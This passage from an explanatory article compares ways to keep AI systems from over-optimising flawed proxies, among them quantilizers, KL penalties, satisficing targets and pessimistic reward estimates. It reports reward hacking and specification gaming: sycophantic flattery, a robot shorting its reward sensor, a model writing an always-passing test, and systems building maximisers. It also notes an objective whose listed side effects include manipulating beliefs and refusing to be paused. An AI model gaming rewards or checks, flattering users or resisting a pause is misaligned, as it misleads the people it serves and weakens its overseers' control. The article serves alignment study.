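The quantilizer at q = 0.6 has a KL divergence of log(1/0.6), or 0.51, from the base policy. The KL-regularised policy has the same divergence when b is about 0.16. Its thumbs-up rate is then higher than the quantilizer's, 0.70 against 0.67, because it is by construction the highest-scoring policy at that divergence. But its average v is only 0.42, against the quantilizer's 0.65, because it gives extravagant flattery 8% of the time. If the thumbs-up rate had matched true value for every reply, the KL-regularised policy would also have had the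 higher average v.

The difference matters most for rare, disastrous actions. Suppose the base policy takes some action once in a million times. A quantilizer with a KL divergence of 1 has a q of 0.37 and takes the action at most 2.7 times in a million. Another policy with the same KL divergence can take it 9.5% of the time, because KL divergence limits the average change in probability, not the change for each action. A KL-regularised policy would take the action that often only if the action's proxy reward were high enough, but disastrous actions that exploit a faulty score may have such high rewards.

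Best-of-n selection also can't make any reply more than n times as likely. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that best-of-n and ideal KL-regularised training each meet an optimality standard similar to the quantilizer's. They add that common algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) don't in practice find the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

Training a quantilizer is harder. A proponent of a related idea calls it an open problem in the comments of Forethought's newsletter. For a short reply, a developer could approximate a quantilizer by generating a hundred replies and picking one at random from the ten with the highest scores. This takes a hundred times as much computation per reply, and it is less practical for a task that takes days.

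### What the base policy and the proxy must be like

Both methods assume that the base policy is worth staying close to. This is doubtful for sycophancy, because the open models tested after each training stage already tended to side with the user's opinion after supervised fine-tuning alone. Keeping such a model close to its base policy would preserve most of that tendency.

The proxy also has to fail in the right direction. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's guarantee to proxies that underrate some actions as well as overrating others. If the proxy overrates the base policy's behaviour by k on average and underrates no action by more than c, then

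average v ≥ average r − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q

If r and v for the five replies are on the same scale, k is 0.0535, and c is 0.20 because the thumbs-up rate understates the value of frank advice. At q = 0.6 the guaranteed value is 0.669 − 0.089 − 0.133, which is about 0.45. The actual value is 0.647, but a developer who trusted only the guarantee would choose the base policy, whose value is certain to be 0.468. Carey also shows that if the errors have no limit in either direction, imitating the base policy is the only strategy with any guarantee.

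Developers can more easily check the assumption in *Correlated Proxies* that the proxy correlates with true value under the base policy, as average speed does with shorter commutes when people drive normally. A short calculation shows how much protection such a correlation gives. Rescale r and v so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and call their correlation ρ. Then r is ρ times v plus an error, and the average error under a new policy is at most √((1 − ρ²) × χ²). Here χ² measures distance from the base policy, as the average squared proportional change in probability. It follows that

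gain in v ≥ (gain in r − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

For the five replies, ρ is 0.44. For a quantilizer whose cut falls between two replies, χ² is 1/q − 1. At q = 0.6 the formula guarantees an average v of about 0.50, which is better than the base policy, but at q = 0.3 it doesn't guarantee any improvement. The developer could estimate ρ by asking careful judges to assess a sample of ordinary replies. But a sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing no extravagant flattery, and the estimate would then be too optimistic.

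Limiting how far a system's actions differ from trusted ones can also be the wrong constraint. According to Kwa and colleagues, *Correlated Proxies* showed that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective, and proposed penalising changes in how often the system reaches each situation. For instance, a recommender might change each day's selection only slightly and still leave a user with very different tastes after a year.

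### Tests in small worlds

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. They first prove that no strategy helps without some assumption about the errors in the reward. The robot could bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes might be the false one. Every policy's worst-case loss of true reward is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

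They then assume that at most k of the N situations the robot can reach have false rewards. They also assume that it can stay wherever it likes, and that good situations are plentiful, so that at least a share 1 − δ of all situations have an observed reward of δ or more. The robot picks one of these at random and stays there. In the worst case all k false rewards are in this group, so the robot's average true reward is at least

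δ × (1 − k/((1 − δ)N))

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(k/N), which guarantees the robot at least (1 − √(k/N))² of the maximum. If one situation in a thousand is corrupt (k/N = 0.001), the guarantee is about 94% of the maximum.

Random choice helps because false rewards tend to be where a maximiser would go, so a robot that picks at random among many good options will probably miss them. In the boat race mentioned earlier, circling earned only about 20% more than a winning run. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect that a quantilizer could give up about 20% of its score and choose from a wide range of winning strategies.

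The outcome can depend on whether the system samples actions or situations. Suppose 99 of 100 actions lead to the same corrupt situation and one leads to a good situation with a slightly lower reward. Everitt and colleagues show that softmax, which makes an action exponentially more likely as its reward rises, ends up in the corrupt situation almost every time. Softmax is the same as KL-regularisation with a base policy that gives every action the same probability. Their quantilizer samples from the two situations, so it has an even chance of reaching the good one, but a quantilizer that sampled actions would do no better than softmax.

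The researchers tested this in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and each goal tile had a true reward of 0.9. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps. Q-learning here is an ordinary maximiser that occasionally moves at random.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
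| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The quantilizer usually did far better, but its results varied widely from run to run, because a run that settled on the corrupt tile earned almost nothing. The formula gives δ = 0.8 for this grid, and that setting nearly always failed when there was only one goal tile. With so few good tiles, the theorem's assumption of plentiful good situations doesn't hold. Everitt and colleagues also define a version for environments where the agent can't stay in one place, but say it needs too much data and computation to be practical.

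Carey tried quantilizers on three more complex games, using recordings of people playing as the base policy. In each game the proxy invited a different trick:

- In a driving game, the proxy was distance to the right, and a maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish.
- In a hopping game, it was forward lean, and a maximiser leaned over and fell.
- In a pinball game, it was the ordinary score, and a maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers that kept bouncing it.

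Quantilizers outperformed the maximiser in all three games. But a system that imitated all the recordings also avoided the tricks, and it did somewhat better than the quantilizers at driving and pinball. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, and only at q = 0.01. Theory had predicted the opposite pattern, since pinball was the one game in which the proxy could only overrate a strategy. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas these systems learned an approximation from a limited number of recordings. The results are therefore stronger evidence for staying close to human behaviour than for optimising within it.

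### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance that a reply's proxy reward exceeds t is 1/t³ under the base policy. A new policy could raise the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This would add more than 1 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in a million would also add more than 1, with a KL divergence of about 0.00003. Under a bell curve, the KL divergence needed for the same gain would rise with t, because extreme rewards become rare much faster.

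A policy can therefore reach any average proxy reward while staying as close to the base policy as the developer likes. If true value has a light tail, a policy very close to the base policy will have about the same average true value. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, though the resulting assistant is about as useful as the original.

They prove a similar result for choosing at random among replies above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of true value and has a much heavier tail, true value falls back to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. However, Taylor's limit on harm still applies for any fixed q.

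The researchers then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored thousands of random or model-written texts, and the rewards were mostly close to a bell curve. They also searched for text that the larger model would score too highly. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only 0.026 in reward, so exploiting it would not be worthwhile. More powerful searches might find worse cases.

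Light tails are not enough to make optimisation safe, though. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and *independent* of true value, weakening the penalty makes true value grow without limit, provided true value has no upper bound. But Gao and colleagues had seen true value fall, which suggests that real errors are not independent. The thumbs-up rate, for example, can't exceed 1 and so has no heavy tail, but its error is largest on the most harmful reply.

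Developers can rule out heavy tails in the reward by bounding it, but where real outcomes can be extreme, the bounded reward is another distorted proxy. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, whose reward would be the same for any loss beyond the limit.

### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

So far the base policy has been the trusted behaviour itself. In practice it is often a model trained to predict what trusted people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this difference is dangerous. Suppose the people would never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand because its training data doesn't rule the action out. A policy that matches the model will take the action one time in a thousand, so its KL divergence from the model is zero, but its KL divergence from the people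 is infinite.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that gives weight to every computable explanation of its data, with more for simpler ones. For each explanation of how people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and predicts reward-maximising behaviour afterwards. Since the event has never happened, the data fit both equally well. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the predictor gives the second explanation at least 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of the first. A policy that waits for the event and then maximises reward therefore has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most 20 bits, or about 14 in the units used above, however long it continues. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

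Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained a copy to play a teacher in a written conversation, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The original Mixtral wrote those replies and served as the base policy. The researchers set a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 for a whole conversation of 256 *tokens* (word fragments).

With the larger KL budget, the teacher learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the teacher could score safely if both stayed silent. Most of the KL divergence came at the start of a conversation, because after several silences Mixtral itself predicted more. With the smaller budget of 10, the teacher did the same less consistently. In GPT-3.5's comparisons of the transcripts, the original model's teaching was rated better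 85% of the time against the smaller budget and 89% against the larger.

At a KL divergence of 10, a system behaves roughly as the base policy would once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the trained teacher was probably further from real people than from the model that imitated them. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the trained teacher was silent at least as often. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total KL divergence, because the average per token can look small even when a system has abandoned normal behaviour.

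The experiment shows that a fairly tight KL budget can allow behaviour that hardly any person would choose. It does not show that a model would switch to a *reward-maximising* plan because such plans are simple. A silent teacher is also not a catastrophe, and Mixtral is not the ideal predictor in the theorem.

The proposed repair is a more cautious imitator. It keeps several plausible explanations of how the trusted people behave and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If two actions have probabilities of 60% and 40% under one explanation and 50% each under another, the imitator uses 50% and 40%, and asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time. As long as the true explanation is among those it keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people would, so a policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence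 from the people. Limiting the policy's divergence from the imitator therefore also limits its divergence from the people, and rules out any action the people would never take.

Requests for help become rarer over time. But the method needs people available to answer them, and nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, though they hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also acknowledge that limiting a system to what people might do would limit how far it could surpass people.

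### Successors and long tasks

A quantilizer that writes software could write a maximiser and let it do the rest of the job. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizing system has no special reason to quantilize when it improves itself or builds other systems. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid handing over to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the base policy. How well this works depends on how rarely the people it imitates delegate in this way. If these people run an optimisation program on one task in a hundred, and this earns the highest proxy reward, a quantilizer will do so on one task in ten at q = 0.1 and on every task at q = 0.01.

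Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. Suppose each decision under the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. Over 100,000 decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. A quantilizer at q = 0.1 can raise the risk per decision to one in 100,000, and the overall chance to about 63%.

The problem is worse when harm requires several steps in a row. If the system quantilizes each step separately, a ten-step sequence can become up to (1/q)¹⁰ times as likely as under the base policy. At q = 0.1, a sequence that the base policy would complete once in ten billion attempts could become certain. Quantilizing over whole plans restores the cap of 1/q, but it leaves the system far less room to improve, because a good plan can then become at most ten times as likely, however many steps it has.

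### What closeness costs

A penalty strong enough to stop a system from gaming its reward may also stop it from learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems with a faulty grader. The model could earn full reward by writing its own test function that always passed. The researchers counted a reply as gaming if it used this trick and its program failed proper tests. The table shows their results, averaged over four instructions to the model.

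| Training | Correct programs | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| KL penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2% | 0.1% |

The ordinary penalty removed the gaming but also most of the improvement. The last method did better. Zhao and colleagues trained the model under an instruction to act as a programmer, but penalised only changes in how it answered without any special instruction. Gaming almost disappeared, even under the programmer instruction. They suggest that discouraging the trick without the instruction made the model less likely to try it during training, so reinforcement learning had fewer chances to reward it.

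The evidence that the penalty stops gaming is stronger than the evidence that it lowers accuracy. With the penalty, gaming fell from about half of all replies to none, whereas the accuracy gains from training without it were only a few points and varied between training runs. Under the programmer instruction, unpenalised training reached 45.4% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, against 40.7% with the ordinary penalty. Without any special instruction, unpenalised training didn't improve accuracy. The experiment covered only one small model and one obvious trick, which the original model never used. A penalty for moving away from the base policy would do less to prevent flattery, which the base policy already produces.

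## Can a system aim for enough instead of the most?

Quantilizers and KL-regularised training restrain a system that would otherwise maximise its proxy. A developer could instead give the system a target it can reach, such as an average thumbs-up rate of 60%, and not reward it for going higher. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who used it to describe how people make decisions.

### How people and firms settle for enough

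Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, questioned the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has clear and extensive knowledge of his circumstances, stable preferences and the skill to calculate which course of action suits them best. Simon later called the alternative *satisficing*. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a review of the research that followed, summarise his basic rule in three steps:

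1. Set a minimum acceptable level.
2. Search until an option meets it, and take that option.
3. If nothing meets it within a fixed period, adjust the level and continue searching.

Used-car dealers set prices this way. Artinger and Gigerenzer found that almost all the dealers they studied in an online market started with a high price and cut it by a set margin at fixed intervals until the car sold. Dealers in areas with more people and more rivals waited less time before each cut. Two nearly identical cars at one dealership could therefore have different prices because one had been there longer.

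Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing usually does worse than calculation when someone knows all the options and their probabilities, but can do better when they don't. A dealer, for example, can't calculate the best price without knowing which buyers will turn up. People may also be unwilling to trade one thing against another. A house buyer can set separate minimums for size and location without deciding how many square metres a shorter commute is worth.

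Simon's rule saves a person from an endless search. AI safety researchers hope it will make a system stop before it reaches options whose scores are high for the wrong reasons. But an AI system may find those options just as easily as the good ones.

### A minimum score for the five replies

A *satisficer* accepts any option that meets a set threshold. Suppose the assistant advising the user with the weak business plan needs a thumbs-up rate r of at least 0.65. The warm reply (0.70), mild flattery (0.80) and extravagant flattery (0.95) all qualify. Frank advice would help the user most, but it fails at 0.60.

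The rule doesn't determine which of the three acceptable replies the assistant gives. If the assistant draws replies from its base policy until one qualifies, it behaves exactly like the quantilizer at q = 0.3, with an average true value v of 0.49. If it starts its search with the highest-scoring reply, it always gives extravagant flattery. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 makes frank advice acceptable too, but no minimum can exclude the highest-scoring reply.

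Some of the economic models that Artinger and colleagues review define satisficing differently, as maximising the probability of reaching the required level. If "enough" means getting a thumbs-up from this user, that kind of satisficer is a maximiser of r and will choose extravagant flattery, which has the best chance of getting one.

### Aiming at a target

SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, rejects satisficing because a satisficer still treats a higher score as better. It instead gives its systems an *aspiration*, a range that some measured quantity should fall within. One example is a climate-managing system told to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP.

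In the simplest version, the quantity is a total that builds up over a task, and the system has to make its expected value equal a given number. It needs a model that predicts the possible results of each action and their probabilities. Working backwards from the end of the task, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals still possible in each situation and after each action. It then repeats four steps:

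1. For each action, it finds the achievable expected total closest to the current target.
2. It picks one action for which this total is at or below the target and one for which it is at or above.
3. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
4. Once it sees the result, it sets a new target for the rest of the task, at the same relative position within the new range of possible totals.

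To illustrate the last step, suppose a language-learning app should produce an average of 30 minutes of practice. Half of its learners are keen. They spend 20 minutes on the first exercise and would then do between 0 and 40 more, depending on what the app offers. The other half are tired, give up on the first exercise after 10 minutes, and would then do at most 10 more. The average total can therefore be between 15 and 40 minutes, and 30 is 60% of the way from the lowest to the highest. So the app aims for 60% of the most each learner would still do, which is 24 more minutes for a keen learner and 6 for a tired one. Their totals are 44 and 16 minutes, which average 30.

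Rescaling guarantees the right average whenever the model is accurate and the original target is possible, although in this example neither learner practises for exactly 30 minutes. Subtracting the minutes already completed would seem simpler, but the average would then be 25. The app would aim for 10 more minutes from the keen learner and 20 from the tired one, who would do only 10.

### Many policies meet the same target

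An average can hide much worse behaviour than a few long practice sessions. Suppose the assistant has to achieve an average r of exactly 0.60. It could always give frank advice, for a v of 0.80. It could also give extravagant flattery 46% of the time and the evasive answer otherwise:

- average r = 0.46 × 0.95 + 0.54 × 0.30 = 0.60
- average v = 0.46 × (−1.00) + 0.54 × 0.20 = −0.35

Both policies meet the target perfectly. The table shows how much such policies can differ, and includes the one closest to the base policy by KL divergence.

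| Target for average r | Best possible v | v of the policy closest to the base | Worst possible v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.35 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.43 | −0.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.72 |
| 0.95 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

A moderate target limits the damage. Even the worst policy with an average r of 0.60 is much better than the maximiser, because it can give extravagant flattery at most 46% of the time. But it is much worse than the base policy, whose average v is 0.468.

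Choosing at random among the permitted actions helps only if few of them are harmful. If the assistant picks its lower candidate at random from replies A and B, and its upper candidate at random from A, C, D and E, its average v is 0.55. If it could also write nine other replies exactly as popular and as harmful as extravagant flattery, the average would fall to 0.32.

The developer could also set a range for each reply instead of for the average. If each reply must have an r between 0.55 and 0.75, only frank advice and the warm reply qualify, so v is at least 0.70. This works because both kinds of flattery happen to score above the range. Subtler flattery with an r of 0.70 would also qualify.

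### Several measures at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several measures. A shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The system aims for any point in a region of acceptable combinations, rather than combining fruit and money into a single score. The region must be *convex*, meaning that a mixture of two acceptable points is also acceptable.

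With several measures, the set of achievable averages can have a complicated shape, so the algorithm works inside a simpler one, a triangle for two measures or a tetrahedron for three, whose corners are the expected totals of a few fixed reference policies. At each step, the algorithm picks one candidate action freely and several others that can pull the average towards the corners. For each candidate, it shifts the target region, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit what that candidate can achieve. It then finds probabilities for the candidates that keep the overall average inside the original region while making the freely chosen action as likely as possible.

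This guarantees an acceptable average if the target region overlaps the triangle at the start. Once the system has its reference policies, the calculation remains manageable as measures are added. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find those policies, but in randomly generated test environments the number of attempts seemed to grow in proportion to the number of measures.

A second measure can rule out most of the bad policies for the five replies. If the average r must still be 0.60, but the average rating a month later must also be at least 0.70, the worst possible v rises from −0.35 to 0.69. The later rating accounts for most of the improvement, since a system that maximised that rating alone would always give frank advice.

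### What should choose between the policies?

When the measures leave many policies open, Dima and colleagues propose using secondary criteria to choose among them. A system could prefer actions that make the total less variable, stay close to a trusted default policy, or avoid situations from which it could make the future very unpredictable. The last criterion measures potential impact.

A preference for low variability favours frank advice if the system counts the predicted thumbs-up rate, because frank advice always scores 0.60, while the mixture of flattery and evasion scores either 0.95 or 0.30. If the system counts actual thumbs-up ratings, each conversation scores 1 or 0, so every policy with an average of 0.60 has the same variance, 0.24, and the criterion can't distinguish between them.

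A developer who prefers the policy closer to the base policy would also choose frank advice over the mixture, since their KL divergences are 1.20 and 1.93. But the closest policy with an average r of 0.60 has a divergence of only 0.09 and an average v of 0.50. KL-regularised training with a penalty of about 0.44 would produce the same policy, so the developer has only replaced choosing a penalty with choosing a target.

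Dima and colleagues advise against fully optimising any of these criteria, because they are trying to avoid the unintended consequences of optimisation. They suggest making the safer-looking actions more likely while keeping some randomness. Short-sighted criteria can also backfire. Suppose a tutoring app must set 14 exercises within a week and can set at most six a day. If each day it sets as few as it can while keeping the target within reach, it sets none for the first four days, two on the fifth, and six on each of the last two.

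With a single target, the system's safety therefore depends mostly on the secondary criteria. SatisfIA's hypothesis is that some useful criteria are largely unrelated to concrete human values, such as how novel the system's behaviour is or how much it changes its environment. This is plausible for a robot that might knock things over but less so for flattery, because judging whether someone should quit a job requires some view of what is good for that person.

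*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a criterion that does concern people, namely their ability to attain a wide variety of goals. But all the system's choices are based on this criterion, so it becomes a new proxy. The system maximises it "softly", favouring better actions without always taking the best one. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which develops the same proposal, lists possible side effects that include strategically manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused.

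### Can a system learn to meet a target?

SatisfIA's first experiments used reinforcement learning. In one version, the agent aimed at every step for an expected reward a fixed fraction of the way from the lowest available to the highest. This worked in *multi-armed bandits*, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs. If the agent aimed halfway, it earned a total halfway between the lowest and highest possible. But when actions also affected what the agent could do next, the relationship between the fraction and the total was no longer predictable. In one small example, the total was 20 times the square of the fraction, so aiming halfway earned 5 instead of 10.

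Agents that tracked a target for the whole task showed promise in bandits but did less well in a boat race and an empty grid. An agent with a target needs accurate reward estimates, whereas an ordinary Q-learning agent only has to identify the best action, which it can do even if all its estimates are too low. Early in training, the target-tracking agents' estimates were too low, so they took the highest-reward actions to reach their targets and overshot. Rescaling matched simple subtraction in the bandit and boat-race tests once the agents estimated the upper and lower limits separately and trained for a million steps instead of 100,000, but results on the empty grid remained poor.

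The project then switched to planning with a known model of the world, which its researchers found worked much better. Dima and colleagues later reported preliminary results suggesting that learning can work when there is only one measure. These results come from small artificial environments, so they are weak evidence about whether an assistant could learn to meet a target with real users.

A system may also have a target it can't reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies this in bandits and finds that if no option is good enough, its satisficing agent keeps exploring without settling on one. The paper compares a fixed target with one the agent adjusts from experience, much as Simon's rule does when a search fails.

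*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) also applies thresholds to language models. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set minimums. It works while the model writes, without retraining it. When GPT-4 compared responses for helpfulness, SITAlign beat the best existing method for combining objectives by a margin of 22.3% at the same harmlessness threshold.

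SITAlign sets minimums only for the secondary rewards, and it applies them to averages over the possible next words. In the five-reply example, if every reply must have a later rating of at least 0.5, a maximiser of r gives the warm reply, as before. If only the *average* later rating has to reach 0.5, it gives extravagant flattery a third of the time and the warm reply otherwise, and v falls from 0.70 to 0.13. SITAlign also has a KL penalty, which would make it less likely to give a rare reply so often.

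### Would a satisficer build a maximiser?

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that a satisficer able to modify itself can easily reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser achieves at least as high an expected score as the satisficer would, and rewriting the decision rule may be simpler than finding a complicated plan that is just good enough.

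A commenter on the post illustrates this with a game show in which an agent wants an expected nine paperclips. The agent gets eight if it loses a coin toss. If it wins, it can take nine or refuse them and get ten. A satisficer knows it will accept the nine, so it expects only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse them and expects nine, so the satisficer can meet its target by becoming a maximiser before the toss. It could instead commit in advance to refusing the nine, without rewriting itself. Armstrong replies that such an agent already behaves like a maximiser.

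Another commenter suggests a target with an upper limit, such as more than eight paperclips but fewer than eleven. A paperclip maximiser would overshoot it, so the agent would have no reason to become one. This is an advantage of aspirations over minimums, but it is weaker if the target is an average. An agent could average exactly nine paperclips by building a machine that makes a million with a probability of nine in a million and none otherwise. Mixing extravagant flattery with evasion exploits an average in the same way.

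Even an agent that can't modify itself might build a separate maximiser to do its work. SatisfIA acknowledges that forbidding a system to maximise would also require forbidding it to cause others to maximise, but leaves this outside the project's scope.

### What would a ceiling cost?

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers satisficers and quantilizers as ways to prevent specification gaming that developers fail to notice. It expects neither to be worthwhile, because weaker optimisation restricts an agent's planning and execution on harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones. It is more favourable to MONA's limit on the reward's time horizon, which it singles out as the notable exception among methods that nobody had tested in frontier systems.

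This is a judgment about likely downsides, not an experimental result. It is most convincing where a higher score nearly always means a better result. For example, if the tests are sound, a coding agent that stops when its program passes 90% of them is worse than one whose program passes them all.

User satisfaction is different, because more of it is not always better for the user. Moving the assistant from extravagant flattery to frank advice lowers the thumbs-up rate by 0.35 and raises true value by 1.80. A limit on watch time would similarly do little harm to a viewer who regrets staying up late, although the company might lose advertising revenue. A ceiling on agreeableness might not reduce satisfaction, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed the more sycophantic assistant less.

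Finding the right level is harder. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* offers one approach for harmlessness. A model wrote 20 replies to each of a set of test prompts, a reward model scored them on a scale from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged which were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the replies scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so the paper argues that a developer can set the threshold at −12 instead of maximising the score. But up to a tenth of the replies that pass could still be harmful, which many developers would not consider good enough.

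The same approach could set a ceiling on thumbs-up ratings if careful judges assessed replies at each level of r. They would find that replies with an r of 0.60 or 0.70 help users and those with an r of 0.95 harm them. The judges would have to repeat this for other kinds of question, because a reply that correctly answers a factual question may deserve a thumbs-up rate of 95%.

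## Does it help to be pessimistic about uncertain rewards?

A ceiling on thumbs-up ratings limits every high score, including the deserved ones, whereas *pessimism* lowers only those that rest on little evidence. The system scores each option by a cautious low estimate of its reward, so it is less likely to choose an option unlike anything people have rated before, however high the predicted reward.

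A system that can keep experimenting has reason to be optimistic instead. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) notes that systems learning from live users commonly use an upper estimate, because trying an uncertain item reveals how good it is. The paper uses a lower, pessimistic estimate because a recommender that learns only from records of past clicks can't check its guesses before acting on them.

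### Counting past ratings

If n users have rated a reply and a share r of them gave it a thumbs-up, a simple lower estimate is

pessimistic score = r − k/√n

where k sets how cautious the system is. The square root appears because the random error in an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many ratings halve the penalty.

Suppose the developer has 1,000 past ratings, divided among the five replies in proportion to their base probabilities, and the observed thumbs-up rates happen to equal the true rates.

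| Reply | Ratings, n | r | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | True value, v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: frank advice | 300 | 0.60 | 0.542 | 0.485 | 0.427 | 0.80 |
| B: evasive answer | 400 | 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.20 |
| C: warm, with warnings | 200 | 0.70 | 0.629 | 0.559 | **0.488** | 0.70 |
| D: mild flattery | 90 | 0.80 | **0.695** | **0.589** | 0.484 | 0.20 |
| E: extravagant flattery | 10 | 0.95 | 0.634 | 0.318 | 0.001 | −1.00 |

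An assistant that maximises the pessimistic score gives mild flattery at k = 1 and k = 2, and the warm reply at k = 3. It stops choosing extravagant flattery once k exceeds 0.71, because only ten users have rated that kind of reply. It keeps choosing mild flattery up to a much higher k, because 90 ratings are enough to show that users like it.

The assistant gives frank advice only when k is between 7.7 and about 39. Above that range, it gives the evasive answer because that answer has the most ratings. Extreme pessimism therefore amounts to copying the base policy's most common reply. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), a theoretical study of lower estimates, finds that choosing the most common option in the data can have better guarantees in some simple problems, but it would be a poor choice here.

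### What more ratings would change

It is hard to justify k = 3 as statistical caution. If the ratings are independent, the chance that a reply's true thumbs-up rate is below its pessimistic score is at most e^(−2k²), by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. That is 14% at k = 1, one in 3,000 at k = 2 and one in 66 million at k = 3. A developer who uses k = 2 can already be almost certain that at least 59% of users would approve of mild flattery. The assistant switches to the warm reply only when the developer doubts the ratings far more than these probabilities justify, and even then the warm reply leads by just 0.004.

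Collecting more data removes that lead. If k stays at 3 and the shares don't change, the assistant returns to mild flattery at about 1,100 ratings in total, and to extravagant flattery at about 17,800. A popular assistant could collect that many quickly. As the developer's estimate of r improves, true value falls from 0.70 to 0.20 and then to −1.

Pessimism corrects errors in *estimating* the proxy, but not a gap between an accurately estimated proxy and true value. Estimation errors can still do a lot of damage. Suppose the assistant can also write 20 unusual replies, each with a true thumbs-up rate of 0.5 and each rated only twice. On average, five of them will get two thumbs-up by luck, and an assistant that maximises the observed rate would choose one of those five over every reply in the table. A pessimistic assistant with k = 1 gives them a score of only 0.29, so it ignores them.

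### Measuring uncertainty without counts

A real assistant hardly ever writes exactly the same reply twice, so n is nearly always zero, and developers need another way to tell how much evidence supports a reward model's score. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common way is to train an *ensemble* of several reward models from different random starting points, and sometimes on different samples of the data. The more their scores for a reply differ, the more uncertain its reward is. Other researchers train one model to predict both a score and its spread, or use a single model's parameters to estimate how far to trust its predictions.

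*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores. Suppose three models score a reply at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3:

- The mean is 0.70. This is not a pessimistic estimate, because one faulty model can pull it up.
- The worst case is 0.30, which is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the reply.
- The uncertainty-weighted score is the mean minus λ times the variance, or 0.70 − 0.08λ, where the developer chooses λ.

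Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

−β × log(average of e^(−score/β))

When β is very large, the formula gives the mean, and when β is close to zero it gives the lowest score. In between, it gives roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For the three scores above, the formula gives 0.66 at β = 1 and 0.41 at β = 0.1.

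### When all the models are wrong together

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, both in reinforcement learning and when choosing among finished replies. Ensembles of separately pre-trained models did better than those whose members differed only in their later training. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted in every ensemble because all the members made similar mistakes.

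Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this by splitting each model's error into a part that all the models share and a part of its own. For J models,

- error variance of the ensemble's mean = shared variance + individual variance / J
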